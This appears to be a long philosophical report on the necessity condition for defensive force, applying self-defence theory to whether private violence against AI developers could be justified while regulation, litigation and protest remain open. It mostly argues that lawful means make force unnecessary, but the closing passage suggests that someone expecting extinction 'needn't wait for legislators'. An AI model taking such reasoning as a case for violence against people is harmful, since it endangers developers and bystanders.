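# The necessity condition on defensive force when lawful means of reducing AI risk remain open

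## What is the necessity condition, and how does it differ from the other limits on defensive force?

In the ethics of self-defence, the necessity condition requires that no less harmful available option would protect the victims well enough. In the usual example, a man is trying to kill someone, and the intended victim can stop him either by killing him or by breaking his arm. If both would work equally well, the victim must break the arm. The philosopher Helen Frowe gives a case like this in The Philosophers' Magazine, and hardly anyone disputes the verdict. It is harder to explain why the killing would be wrong, because most of the usual reasons against killing don't apply. The man is to blame for the danger, his death would be no worse than the death he is trying to cause, and killing him would certainly stop him, so the only objection is that a less harmful option would work too.

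Legislatures can remove the necessity condition and keep other limits on defensive force. Florida did so in 2005 with its "stand your ground" law. A defender there must still reasonably believe she faces serious harm, but Frowe points out that she has no legal duty to cross the road, even if doing so would avoid the threat.

Besides being necessary, defensive force (harm or coercion used to stop a threat to oneself or to others) has to meet several other requirements. People have rights against being killed or injured, so we first need to explain how such force can be permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) introduces liability to defensive harm with the case of an attacker who is about to murder a man out of jealousy. The man can survive only by throwing a grenade at the attacker. Through his own conduct, the attacker has lost the right not to suffer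 a certain harm used in defence. If the grenade injures him, he has no complaint and no claim to compensation, and he is not permitted to fight back. He does not lose every protection he had, because he is liable only to a certain harm.

A lesser-evil justification, by contrast, can permit harming someone who has done nothing to lose any right. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side-track where it will kill one workman. If the bystander may turn the trolley, that is because infringing the workman's right prevents a much greater harm. Preventing a slightly greater harm would not be enough, because the workman keeps his right, and many people think his family has a claim to compensation. McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, also distinguishes killing that wrongs its victim but averts a disaster from killing that does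 not wrong him. Necessity limits both kinds of justification. If the bystander could also turn the trolley onto an empty track, saving the five would not justify turning it towards the workman.

Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive given the harm prevented. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman is about to slap another for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and the victim's only available defence is a flamethrower. Using it would satisfy the necessity condition, since nothing milder would stop the slap, but it would still be wrong, so the victim has to take the slap. The broken-arm case is the reverse, because the killing is proportionate but unnecessary. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, the philosopher Seth Lazar traces the difference to what the defender compares. To judge proportionality, the defender compares using force with letting the threat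 happen, and to judge necessity, with the other ways of averting or reducing the threat.

How much harm a defender may do also depends on who suffers it. A defender may do a culpable attacker more harm than the attacker threatens, but may harm an innocent bystander only if the good achieved considerably exceeds that harm. Philosophers call the first test narrow proportionality and the second wide proportionality.

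The last limit is the success condition, which requires that force have a real chance of averting the threat. In another of Frowe's cases, a murderer has been poisoning his victim for a week, and the victim has now taken a lethal dose for which there is no antidote. Harming the murderer can no longer save the victim, so it might be punishment or revenge, but it can't be defence.

Some philosophers think this condition is too strict. Daniel Statman imagines a man surrounded by killers, with a few bullets left and no hope of escape, and finds it absurd that morality should forbid him to shoot. Statman argues that the man can still defend his honour or moral standing. Frowe accepts a version of this, but only against culpable attackers and only for moderate harms. On her view, the defender might be permitted to break an attacker's wrist on these grounds, but not to kill, blind or paralyse him.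 Lazar doubts the condition for a different reason. A course with poor odds can still be the best one available, so he treats prospects of success as part of judging proportionality and necessity, not as a separate requirement. That seems right, and it explains why people arguing about whether force is necessary keep returning to whether it would work.

### Four objections to private force

Private force is force used by people who have no legal authority to use it. Writers who oppose private force against AI developers tend to give several reasons together: it is unnecessary, it would not work, it is disproportionate, and private people have no authority to use it. Different facts would refute each reason.

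The necessity objection is that something less harmful would protect people well enough. The possible alternatives are the lawful means of regulation, litigation, advocacy, lawful protest, international agreement and persuasion. The objection holds even against force that would succeed, but it fails if the lawful means are closed or too weak to protect people well enough. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse*, a study of political violence over technology, describes a pattern in earlier episodes: people blamed a technology for concentrated harm, individuals or institutions were visibly connected with it, and people perceived institutional channels as closed. However, people can perceive a channel as closed without having good evidence that it is.

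The success objection has received the most attention. Yudkowsky (2026) makes it at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, though he expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it. He argues that a ban on such systems would have to hold everywhere, because if one company stopped, its researchers would move and its competitors would buy the chips. He adds that desperation doesn't change this: "Even if you throw away all your morals, that doesn't make it work." *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* goes further and argues that violence would raise the risk, partly because it would move the dispute from argument, where safety advocates can compete, to physical force, where they would lose quickly.

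These arguments are strong but incomplete on their own. One reader replied to Yudkowsky's essay that some people hear the argument and ask whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical. Yudkowsky has denied meaning that, but the question arises whenever the success objection is the only one offered. The necessity objection resolves this question, because even force that would work is wrong if a less harmful option would protect people well enough.

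Proportionality does little to rule out even killing or maiming for someone who believes that everyone may die, because almost no harm to a liable person is excessive compared with the deaths of eight billion people. Even a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion lives is worth eight thousand lives in expectation. This arithmetic makes the argument for force look frightening, but it leaves out the chance that force makes the catastrophe more likely. It also applies equally to lawful means, since slightly improving the odds of a treaty could save an enormous number of lives in expectation too. So large stakes cannot favour force until someone has compared it with the alternatives, and that comparison is part of the necessity condition.

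The authority objection concerns who is acting. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that states would enforce by military means if necessary, but he distinguishes state force from outbursts by individuals. State force at its best, he argues, is predictable and avoidable and comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn, whereas nobody can plan around individual outbursts. Philosophers of war disagree about how fundamental such a distinction is. Traditionalists hold that states have rights to fight that other groups lack. Revisionists answer that people may defend their rights without going through a state. Lazar takes a middle position, that fighting without authorisation is an additional wrong to be weighed with everything else. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that when Parliament used force against Charles I, its legitimacy came more from keeping to norms the king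 was violating than from being part of the state.

Several philosophers hold that consent also limits defensive force, so that nobody may defend people who validly refuse the defence. Private force against AI developers would be on behalf of everyone alive, and nobody has asked them whether they want it. How much this matters is disputed, because refusal by some people does not obviously make it wrong to defend the rest. If a man is beating his five adult children and only one of them wants a rescuer to step in, most people think that the rescuer may do so.

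This report covers the necessity objection, and the success objection where it bears on necessity. The likelihood of success matters to necessity because a harm that cannot avert a threat cannot be necessary for averting it, and because a defender comparing options must consider how likely each is to work. The authority objection may well be sound too, but the argument from necessity does not rely on it.

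### The case at issue

Some people, including several who have worked on AI, believe that its developers are imposing a risk of catastrophe on everyone. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts how a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. A passer-by is ordinarily morally permitted to use force against a gunman to save a stranger, so someone who accepts estimates like Hubinger's may ask whether force against AI developers would also be defence of others. A member of the protest group Stop AI has already claimed a "right of necessity", though for non-violent direct action, according to KQED's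 *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

We can assume for the sake of argument that the risk is real and that developers bear some responsibility for it, though people dispute both claims. Franzen himself worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

It is harder to say how responsible someone must be for a threat before she is liable to defensive force. The standard test case is a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car through no fault of her own and is about to hit someone. McMahan thinks she is liable because she knowingly chose a risky activity. Critics reply that bad luck in an ordinary activity is far too little to make a person lose her right to life, and on a stricter view only blameworthy people can be liable. Burri's *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability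 to Defensive Harm* examines whether permissible but foreseeably risky conduct makes someone liable when it goes wrong. Unlike the driver, some AI developers have stated the danger publicly and carried on, which strengthens the claim that they are responsible. But each developer is one contributor among many, and philosophers disagree about whether a small or indirect contribution reduces the harm a person is liable to.

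The concession is also limited. Having some responsibility for a risk does not make a person liable to just any harm, and the concession leaves open whether anyone can be liable to unnecessary harm. It does not extend to family members, neighbours or anyone else nearby. It is needed because the question of necessity hardly arises otherwise. If there is no serious risk, or if developers are not responsible for it, force against them is wrong on simpler grounds.

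### Four kinds of action

People who want to stop AI development have taken or discussed actions that vary widely in how much they harm people.

Lawful protest is the mildest of the alternatives that a defender of force has to rule out. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a July 2026 march through San Francisco whose only demand was that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing frontier development if all the others credibly do the same. A reply in the forum thread *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo* distinguishes lawsuits, harsh criticism and support for regulation from violence, and endorses some of them.

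Non-violent law-breaking, such as a blockade, comes next. A blockade injures nobody if it goes as planned, but it coerces people who want to get in or out, so it counts as mild force. In February 2025, members of Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office. A jury later convicted a 68-year-old participant of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse (Local News Matters, *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters*, 2026). Before the verdict, she told Gazetteer SF that her lawyer would argue the necessity defence, a plea in criminal law that breaking the law was the only reasonable way to avoid a greater harm (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*). The defence resembles the moral necessity condition,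 but courts apply their own tests to it.

Use of the word "violence" varies most for damage to property. *You can't trust violence*, a 2026 essay by an advocate of reducing AI risk, accepts that attacking things is importantly different from attacking people, but still favours the word "violence" for both. Owners may use proportionate force to protect their property, so an attack on it can escalate, and arson is hard to commit without endangering someone. The essay does not count graffiti as violence. For judging necessity, it is better to keep property damage separate from violence against people because the two differ in how much harm they do, but any danger that property damage poses to people must count as part of its harm.

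The organised groups reject violence against people, the gravest kind. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, rules out all illegal action. Stop AI has used blockades, but its non-violence policy excludes attacks on people and property. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that both groups condemned the attack of 10 April 2026.

The order matters because each milder kind of action is a possible alternative to the harsher ones. Even if regulation, lawsuits and every other lawful means had failed, violence against people would be unnecessary if a blockade, which is illegal but far less harmful, would protect people just as well.

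## What exactly does necessity compare, and why does unnecessary force wrong even a liable person?

Two ways of stopping a threat rarely protect people equally well, though the broken-arm case assumes they do. A lawsuit and a blockade would differ in both their chance of success and the harm they do, so a defender has to compare harm and protection together.

### Comparing the options

To make the comparison, the defender lists the available options and estimates how likely each is to avert the threat and how much harm it risks. She then weights those harms by who would suffer them and asks whether the extra protection from a harsher option justifies its extra harm.

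An option is available to a defender if she can take it and has evidence that she can. In two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a perfect karate chop that might harmlessly knock out an attacker isn't available to someone who has never learned karate, and a hidden trapdoor isn't available to someone who has no evidence that it is there. It is less clear whether a private person must also count what other people could do, such as pass a law.

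Lazar (2012) argues in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* that necessity depends more on the defender's evidence than on the full facts. When someone can shoot an attacker dead, there is almost always some exact spot and angle at which a bullet would disable her without killing her. If that possibility counted as an alternative, killing would almost never be necessary, which Lazar calls "a very short route to pacifism". Anyone who thinks lethal defence is sometimes justified must therefore treat necessity as evidence-relative, judging it by what a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would conclude.

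A defender can also violate that standard even if, by luck, nobody dies. Suppose she could stop an attacker with a single rifle shot that would kill him but spare the bystander next to him. She throws a grenade instead, and by a fluke it kills no one. Throwing the grenade was still unnecessary, because on her evidence it risked far more harm than the shot. She has to compare the harm she can expect each option to risk, regardless of how much harm actually results.

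Morally weighted harm is harm given more or less weight according to whether the person harmed is liable to it. The weighting matters because comparing injuries by severity alone gives the wrong answer in simple cases. In a case the encyclopedia calls Ledge, a man can save himself from a culpable attacker by pushing the attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off himself, which will break his own arm. If a broken leg is worse than a broken arm, then on severity alone he must jump, but most people think he may push the attacker. The usual explanation is that the attacker is liable to defensive harm, so his broken leg counts for less.

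McMahan makes a similar point in *The Limits of Self-Defense*. A victim can incapacitate her would-be killer either by breaking his arm or in a way that leaves him unhurt but breaks a bystander's finger. She should break the arm, although a broken finger is the smaller injury. But if she must either kill him or give the bystander a painful bruise, McMahan thinks she should bruise the bystander, because the attacker's life still counts for more than a bruise, even though it counts for less than it would if he were innocent.

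### Lazar's definition

Lazar arrives at his definition by rejecting simpler ones. Suppose a defender has a 0.5 chance of surviving if he disarms his attacker, which would break her rib, and a 0.9 chance if he shoots her dead. A rule requiring the least harmful option that could work would make him disarm her, even if disarming had only a 0.1 chance of success. Such a rule gives almost no weight to the defender's interests.

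We might instead let the defender maximise his chance of survival, provided that the harm is proportionate. But if disarming the attacker would break a rib and give the defender a 0.85 chance of survival, this rule would let him kill the attacker for an extra 0.05. Treating "similar" chances as equal doesn't solve the problem, because the same sort of counterexample appears wherever we set the limit of similarity. Lazar concludes that no threshold will work and that we have to trade the harms off directly.

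He defines defensive harm as necessary if and only if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with each less harmful alternative, the extra reduction in risk to the victims justifies the extra risk of morally weighted harm.

A simplified formula makes the structure easier to see. Let A be a harsher option and B a milder one. Let H stand for the morally weighted harm that an option risks inflicting, and V for the harm that the defender can expect it to spare the victims. Then A passes the comparison with B only if:

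H(A) − H(B) ≤ V(A) − V(B)

Necessity compares the extra harm a harsher option inflicts with the extra protection it provides. Lazar states this comparison as an inequality in a footnote and illustrates it with small numbers. If the milder option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while the harsher one inflicts 15 and averts 14, the defender who chooses the harsher option inflicts five more units to avert only four more. At least one of those five units serves no purpose, so the harsher option is unnecessary.

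When two options differ only in their chance of preventing a single harm, the extra protection on the right side is [p(A) − p(B)] × L, where L is the size of the threatened harm and p is an option's chance of preventing it. A very large L magnifies the difference between the two chances, whichever option has the better chance. Injuries the defender would suffer in carrying out an option also belong on this side, because they reduce how well it protects her.

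The harsher option has to pass a comparison with every milder one, usually including doing nothing. Doing nothing inflicts no harm and averts none, so comparing force with it is the test of proportionality. Lazar infers that necessary force is always proportionate as long as the defender has at least one proportionate option. On his definition, then, using the flamethrower to stop a slap is unnecessary as well as disproportionate. It would count as necessary only under the simpler test of whether anything milder would work.

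We shouldn't take the formula too literally, because nobody can measure morally weighted harm in units, and Lazar himself describes the trade-off as unstructured. But it helps clarify what a defender of force has to establish. She has to show that force is more likely to succeed than a milder option, by a large enough margin to justify the additional harm. Pointing out that the milder option might fail isn't enough, because force might fail too.

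### Why the mildest means is not always the right one

In the encyclopedia's example, a victim can kill his attacker, which gives him a 0.9 chance of survival, or break the attacker's arm, which gives him a 0.1 chance. Killing seems necessary. If breaking the arm would instead give him a 0.7 chance, killing no longer seems so clearly necessary, and perhaps it violates the condition.

A made-up example illustrates why the verdict shifts. The victim's death counts as 100 units, the attacker's death as 40 after the discount, and the attacker's broken arm as 4. The example assumes that each option injures the attacker whether or not it saves the victim. Killing the attacker therefore does 36 more units of weighted harm than breaking the attacker's arm.

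| Chance of survival if the victim breaks the arm | Extra chance from killing | Extra protection | Extra harm | Is killing necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 80 | 36 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 20 | 36 | No |

With these weights, the verdict changes at the point where breaking the arm has a 0.54 chance of success. Discounting harm to the attacker more heavily would raise that point. If his death counted as only 15 units and his broken arm as 1.5, killing him would add 13.5 units of harm and would meet the necessity condition even if breaking his arm had a 0.7 chance of success. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about necessity if they give the attacker's life different weights.

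A rule that defenders must always use the mildest means is too strict. If the mildest means had only a 0.1 chance of success, the victim would have to accept a nine-in-ten chance of death to spare a would-be murderer's life. But the traditional understanding of necessity is too permissive. As McMahan describes it, a defensive act is unnecessary only if some less harmful means has at least an equal chance of success, which would let a defender do much more harm for a tiny gain in safety.

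In one of McMahan's counterexamples, ten culpable people are about to kill a hundred innocent ones. A third party could kill all ten, with a 99 per cent chance of saving all hundred. Or she could kill one of the ten and be certain of saving all hundred, but two bystanders would die as a side effect. The second plan kills fewer people and is more likely to work, so the traditional view favours it. McMahan thinks she should kill the ten and accept the slightly lower chance of success. On his trade-off reading, the necessary option is the one with the morally best balance between harm prevented and harm caused.

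He also suggests finding that balance by taking the least harmful option as the default and asking whether the greater harm would be proportionate as a way of avoiding only what the victim would suffer under that default. Suppose a woman can kill her attacker and escape unhurt, or incapacitate him harmlessly but get a painful bruise. Killing him would spare her only the bruise, so it is unnecessary. If the harmless option would instead leave him able to break both her legs, killing him might well be necessary.

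Repeating this comparison across a long list of options may not produce a consistent ranking. One option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third, because a new consideration may matter when we compare the first and third directly. McMahan admits this, though he suspects that every method of ranking defensive options has the same problem.

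More than one option can satisfy the necessity condition. A victim who could permissibly kill her attacker may instead break his arm and accept more danger, since she is entitled to take that risk herself. McMahan suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her is not permitted to make that choice for her if both options would burden the third party equally. He leaves the question open, but it could matter for AI risk, where private force would mainly be in defence of others.

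Lawful means can therefore make force unnecessary even if they are somewhat less likely to succeed, because they do so much less harm. But force may still be necessary when a lawful means remains open, since that means might have almost no chance of working and might also do harm. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, observes that failed diplomacy can give an aggressor time to arm and make the eventual war bloodier, so he subtracts each alternative's harms from its benefits before comparing it with war. Someone worried about AI could make the same complaint about a lawsuit that takes five years.

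Doubts about liability also affect the comparison. Lazar points out that someone facing an unprovoked attacker can see the threat and usually knows who is responsible for it. Soldiers often don't know whether the larger threat is unjustified or how much a particular enemy contributes to it. The less sure a defender is about these things, the less she may discount the harm she inflicts, and the harder necessity is to satisfy. In an extreme case she may have to surrender or use non-violent means, "even if they are highly unlikely to succeed".

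A private person considering force against AI developers seems closer to the soldier. He would rely on other people's estimates of the danger, and he would rarely know what a particular employee has done to increase or reduce it. Even if developers bear some responsibility, he can't infer from that alone how far to discount harm to any one of them.

### Other ways of doing as much good

On the standard view, necessity compares different ways to save particular victims from a particular threat. Oberman, Tadros and Frowe have challenged this. In one of Frowe's cases, two runaway trolleys are heading for different groups of five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. She can send trolley A down a side-track where it will kill a workman, or send trolley B down an empty one. Diverting A is the only way to save the five people in its path, so on the standard view killing the workman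 is necessary. But killing him seems plainly wrong, because she could save the other five without killing anyone.

It is less clear that the same reasoning protects an attacker who is liable to be killed. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two people. Saving Alice requires killing the man who is trying to murder her, while saving Vicky from a different would-be murderer requires only a loud noise. Killing is necessary to save Alice but not to save a life. If saving a life is what matters, the rescuer should make the noise.

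Oberman defends the wider comparison in *Killing and rescuing* (2020). A University of Edinburgh report of a talk on the paper illustrates the argument with a rescuer who must choose between killing an attacker to save a stranger and driving another stranger, a hiker with a snakebite, to hospital. Oberman argues that the aim important enough to justify killing is saving a life, and the rescuer can achieve that by driving the hiker.

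Another of Oberman's cases has only one victim, a woman who has had a stroke and will be paralysed on her left side unless a rescuer injects her with a drug immediately. An attacker is about to inject her with a chemical that will paralyse her right side. The rescuer can give her the drug or kill the attacker, but not both. Killing is the only way to stop the attacker, but either choice saves one side of her body. If she doesn't mind which side she keeps, killing the attacker seems to gain her nothing that the drug wouldn't.

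A critic might answer that murder is worse than death by snakebite, so preventing a murder is a separate aim with its own justification for killing. Oberman accepts that murder may be worse, but argues that the difference would have to be important enough to justify killing. Murder may damage its victim's honour, but the victim may already have resisted, and a stranger's rescue may do nothing to assert her standing as an agent.

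This position has large consequences because, on Oberman's figures, some anti-poverty programmes can save a life for $3,000 to $4,000. But it isn't pacifism, since killing can still be necessary when the rescuer has special reason to favour the victim, when no equally valuable rescue is possible without killing, or when the alternative would demand too much of the rescuer. A rescuer who will save both the victim and the hiker may also kill the attacker.

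On the wider comparison, someone considering force to reduce AI risk would have to consider whether they could prevent as much harm in some other field. Few threats are as large as human extinction, but the relevant good is only the amount by which that person's force would reduce the danger, which could be very small or negative. The argument from lawful means doesn't depend on this wider comparison, because regulation and treaties aim to protect the same people from the same threat and so count as alternatives even on the standard view.

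### Whom does unnecessary force wrong?

A gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff. She has a gun, but she also has a parachute that he doesn't know about, and she could jump to safety at little risk. She shoots him instead. Most philosophers agree that she acts wrongly, but they disagree about whether she wrongs the gunman, since he was trying to murder her. If she does, he may have a claim to compensation and perhaps even a right to shoot back.

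Internalists think that the victim wrongs the gunman if she shoots him when she could jump to safety instead. On their view, nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm, so the gunman keeps his right not to be shot. McMahan defends this by arguing that the purpose of liability is to settle who should suffer harm when someone has to. If the victim can jump, nobody has to suffer, so nobody is liable. This is also how McMahan separates liability from desert. A wrongdoer might deserve to suffer even when his suffering would help no one, but he can be liable only to harm that serves a purpose.

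McMahan's clearest example involves an attacker who rushes at a woman with a meat cleaver. She has one bullet and can stop him by shooting him in one leg, or she can wait until his legs line up and shoot through both. Suppose instead that she has two bullets, brings him down with one, and then fires the other into his good leg. The second shot clearly wrongs him, and McMahan sees no important difference between firing it and waiting to injure both legs with a single bullet.

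Internalism's main difficulty is that it seems to give attackers a right of self-defence. If the gunman isn't liable, his victim is threatening him with harm that would wrong him, and people may ordinarily defend themselves against such harm. It would be strange if a would-be murderer were allowed to kill his victim because she had not used her parachute.

McMahan answers that the gunman bears more responsibility than she does for the fact that one of them will be harmed. He may knock the gun from her hand, even if this injures her, provided that he then stops threatening her, but he may not kill her. His claim to compensation is limited for the same reason. Helen Frowe and Jonathan Parry, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, object that although the gunman may be more blameworthy, the victim's own choice not to jump made harm unavoidable. That objection seems right, but it does not show that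 the gunman may kill her, because he could have a right not to be shot and still have lost the right to defend himself with lethal force.

Externalists avoid the problem. They hold that a person's liability depends on what he is like and what he has done, not on the defender's options. The gunman is liable because he is culpably trying to kill someone. Shooting him doesn't wrong him, even if it is unnecessary, and he may not shoot back. The victim still acts wrongly in that case, because externalists treat necessity as a separate condition on permissible force.

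This is less convincing when the person posing the threat has made an innocent mistake. A homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's identical twin, who has done nothing wrong, rings her doorbell because his car has broken down, and she takes aim at him. He could step aside, but he kills her instead. On the standard externalist view, she has no personal complaint, and the killing is wrong only in some impersonal way. Yet it seems obvious that he wrongs her and that her family could demand compensation.

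Frowe defends a compromise, proportionate-means externalism, on which a person can be liable to more than the least harmful means of stopping him, provided the harm is proportionate and is a means of averting the threat. On this view, the gunman on the cliff is liable to be shot, but the poisoner whose victim is already beyond help is not liable to anything. This is more plausible about pointless harm, but it doesn't exempt the homeowner from liability, since killing her does avert the threat.

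McMahan's example of the two legs also counts against the view that pointless harm wrongs an attacker but unnecessary harm doesn't. On that view, firing a second bullet at a man who is already down wrongs him, but waiting until one bullet will go through both legs does not. His injuries are the same in both cases, so it is hard to believe that he has a complaint in only one.

Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong think that attackers forfeit their ordinary right against defensive harm but keep a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm when other people can avoid harming them without much burden to themselves. Shooting the gunman violates this humanitarian right, so it wrongs him even though he is partly liable. The same right explains why the homeowner has a complaint.

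Critics doubt that the second right explains why unnecessary force wrongs a liable person. Fabre (2021), in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force*, replies that the proposal seems to assume what it needs to prove. It must explain why an attacker who can forfeit his right not to be harmed doesn't also forfeit his right not to suffer avoidable harm. Steinhoff, in *Firth and Quong on Liability to Defensive Harm*, calls the distinction between the two rights spurious.

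Quong later tried to base the necessity condition on the duty to rescue. Even convicted murderers have a right to be rescued from a prison fire if the rescue wouldn't burden the rescuer too much, and Quong argues that an attacker keeps the same right against his victim. Fabre objects that a woman who could leave a party but stays and kills her attacker is harming him, and that calling this a failure to rescue him strains the meaning of the words. She also finds the position incoherent because it implies that the attacker has lost his right not to be killed but still has a right to a rescue that consists in not being killed.

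Joseph and Pummer (2023) raise a different objection to Quong in *Rescue and Necessity*. A man is trying to sever a woman's arm while an unrelated runaway trolley is about to sever her legs. One way of stopping him would destroy his finger. She could instead press a button that would stop him, destroy his whole arm, and move her out of the trolley's path. Saving her own legs would justify not rescuing a stranger's arm, but it doesn't seem to justify destroying the attacker's, so he must have kept something stronger than a right to rescue. This looks like a serious problem for Quong, though it doesn't show that internalism is true.

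### Steinhoff's dissent

Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, goes further than most externalists in denying that culpable attackers have a complaint. Suppose Frank tries to kill you because he doesn't like your nose, and you shoot him in the chest when you could have stopped him just as easily with a taser. If Frank complains as he dies that you used more force than you needed, Steinhoff thinks "Look who's talking" is a fair reply, because Frank broke the terms on which people respect each other's rights and can't insist on them now. Kant similarly held that you might owe moderation to yourself or to humanity, but not to your attacker.

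Steinhoff nevertheless thinks that shooting Frank is unjustified. An act can be wrong even if the person it harms has no right against it. If a pharmacy owner has told you that you may smash his window whenever you like, smashing it doesn't violate his rights, but it would still be wrong if you knew that his brother would respond by killing a hundred people.

Steinhoff bases the necessity condition on the interests of people other than the attacker. Defenders have to take fair precautions against violating the rights of the innocent, and using only necessary force is one such precaution. The resulting condition is harsh on attackers. Steinhoff rejects the demand for literally the least harmful means. He also denies that defensive force needs any chance of success, which matters when defence is futile.

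German law similarly separates whether force is justified from whether the attacker can complain about it. A defender who uses excessive force out of fear or confusion acts without justification, but normally owes the attacker no compensation. This shows that the distinction can work in practice, but not that Steinhoff has found the right basis for the necessity condition. His explanation seems weakest when nobody else could be in danger. If the woman with one bullet knows that she and the man with the cleaver are alone, and has no doubt about what he is doing, sparing his second leg doesn't seem to protect any innocent people.

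Almost everyone in the debate concludes that a defender may not use unnecessary force, but they disagree about why. McMahan, Firth and Quong think such force wrongs the attacker. Frowe and other externalists treat necessity as a limit on what a defender may do that is separate from the attacker's liability, and Steinhoff bases that limit on the protection of the innocent.

Daniel Schwartz is a partial exception. He considers a victim who deliberately destroys his taser and can then stop a murderer only by shooting him. Schwartz suggests that the shooting might violate necessity and still be permissible, because the murderer's death would be a lesser evil than the victim's. Jonas Haeg has criticised the argument. Even if it succeeds, it applies to someone who no longer has milder options, so it would not permit force by someone who still does.

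For force against AI developers, the choice between these theories affects who has a complaint more than whether the force is permissible. Some developers may sincerely and reasonably believe that their work makes AI safer. If they are mistaken, they are more like the homeowner than the gunman. Steinhoff's argument that culpable attackers have no complaint doesn't apply to them, because he accepts that innocent aggressors keep their right against unnecessary force.

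## Do courts and legislatures count as alternatives for a private person?

A private person who fears AI can't pass a law, sign a treaty or order a company to stop. He has to ask the people who have those powers to use them. Only options that a defender can take count as available, so regulation and treaties may seem not to be among his. If we count only what he can do alone, he can use force or make requests that may achieve nothing.

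### Calling the police

The simplest option that relies on other people is calling the police. Bowen (2016), in *Necessity and Liability*, describes a woman whose attacker will kill her unless she acts. She can kill him, or she can retreat without risk or loss and alert the police, who will subdue him without hurting him. She knows that either would work. Bowen thinks that killing the attacker would be unnecessary and would wrong him. Yet the milder option works only if officers she doesn't command subdue him. People who think she may stand her ground say that she needn't take this option, which is different from denying that she has it.

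Force against AI developers would also depend on other people, because it could reduce the danger only if other companies, investors and governments reacted by slowing down. If an option is unavailable whenever its success depends on what strangers decide, this kind of force is unavailable too.

Bowen's case is easy because the police are certain to come and to succeed, whereas a legislature may ignore a request to restrict AI. A defender can count that against the lawful option when he compares it with force, but the lawful option is still an alternative even if it is unlikely to succeed.

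### Several possible defenders

Most discussions of necessity involve a single defender. Linda Eggert (2024), in *Necessity and Other-Defence*, asks how the condition applies when there are several. Suppose X could stop Z's attack only by killing Z, while Y could stop it by mildly injuring her. On what Eggert calls the agent-centred conception of necessity, only X's own options count in judging what is necessary for X. Killing Z is therefore necessary for X, whatever Y could do. On the target-centred conception, which Eggert defends, Z should suffer no more harm than it takes to avert her threat, no matter who inflicts it. Killing her is then unnecessary, because Y could stop her with a mild injury.

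Eggert's main argument is that defensive harm is only a means of preventing unjust harm, not a punishment, so we have reason to keep it as small as possible no matter who inflicts it. What a defender needs to do also depends on many things outside his control, such as whether the attacker has a weakness or the victim has a weapon. Eggert sees no principled reason to count facts like these and ignore the presence of another rescuer.

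Her argument is most persuasive when the person posing the threat has done little wrong. Suppose the careful driver who has lost control of her car is about to kill a pedestrian. He can save himself only by blowing up the car with her inside, but a rescuer can and will press a button that raises spikes from the road, which would injure the driver without killing her. The agent-centred conception implies that the pedestrian would still meet the necessity condition if he killed her, which is hard to believe.

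The argument also applies to harm to bystanders. In another of Eggert's cases, a villain is about to drop a man into a crocodile swamp. The man can save himself by shoving the villain away, but this would make a bystander fall and lose two toes. That harm would be proportionate, since the man's life is at stake. But if a rescuer can and will push the villain away without hurting the bystander, Eggert thinks the man should leave it to her.

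Eggert applies the target-centred conception only to people who could avert the same threat. It doesn't determine which of two victims a rescuer should save, so it is narrower than Oberman's proposal that necessity should compare different ways of saving a life. It still covers regulation meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, because a legislator and a private defender would be protecting the same people from the same danger. A statute would also do much less harm than an assault.

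Some philosophers think defending oneself has a value that being rescued lacks. Michael Robillard argues that defending one's honour can justify force even when someone else could avert the threat with less harm. Eggert mentions that Frederick Douglass and Frantz Fanon, among others, valued freeing oneself well above being freed by others. She replies that honour is an additional goal of defence, so it affects proportionality but not the comparison between means. Bowen agrees with Frowe that honour could justify only moderate harm, so it wouldn't permit killing the attacker in the police case. The objection seems even weaker when the alternative to force is political action, because people who vote, sue and campaign are already acting for themselves.

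### When the other defender refuses

A harder problem is that Y may be able to act but unwilling. For most of her argument, Eggert assumes that the rescuer is willing and that the victim knows it. A legislature that could restrict AI and doesn't is more like a rescuer who could press the button to raise the spikes but won't. In that case, the pedestrian may surely save himself. It would be absurd to require him to die because somebody else could have helped and chose not to.

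Eggert accepts much of this. A victim who can't know whether help will come may defend himself on the evidence he has, even if a rescuer was about to act. The size of the threat matters too. Suppose a trolley is about to break a man's legs, and he can divert it so that it breaks a bystander's foot instead. If someone else can probably stop the trolley without hurting anyone, Eggert thinks the man may have to wait and take the risk, partly because he could recover and receive compensation. If the trolley would kill him and diverting it would break the bystander's leg, he needn't wait. Nobody can compensate the human race for its extinction, so a person who expects that outcome could argue from Eggert's reasoning that he needn't wait for legislators.

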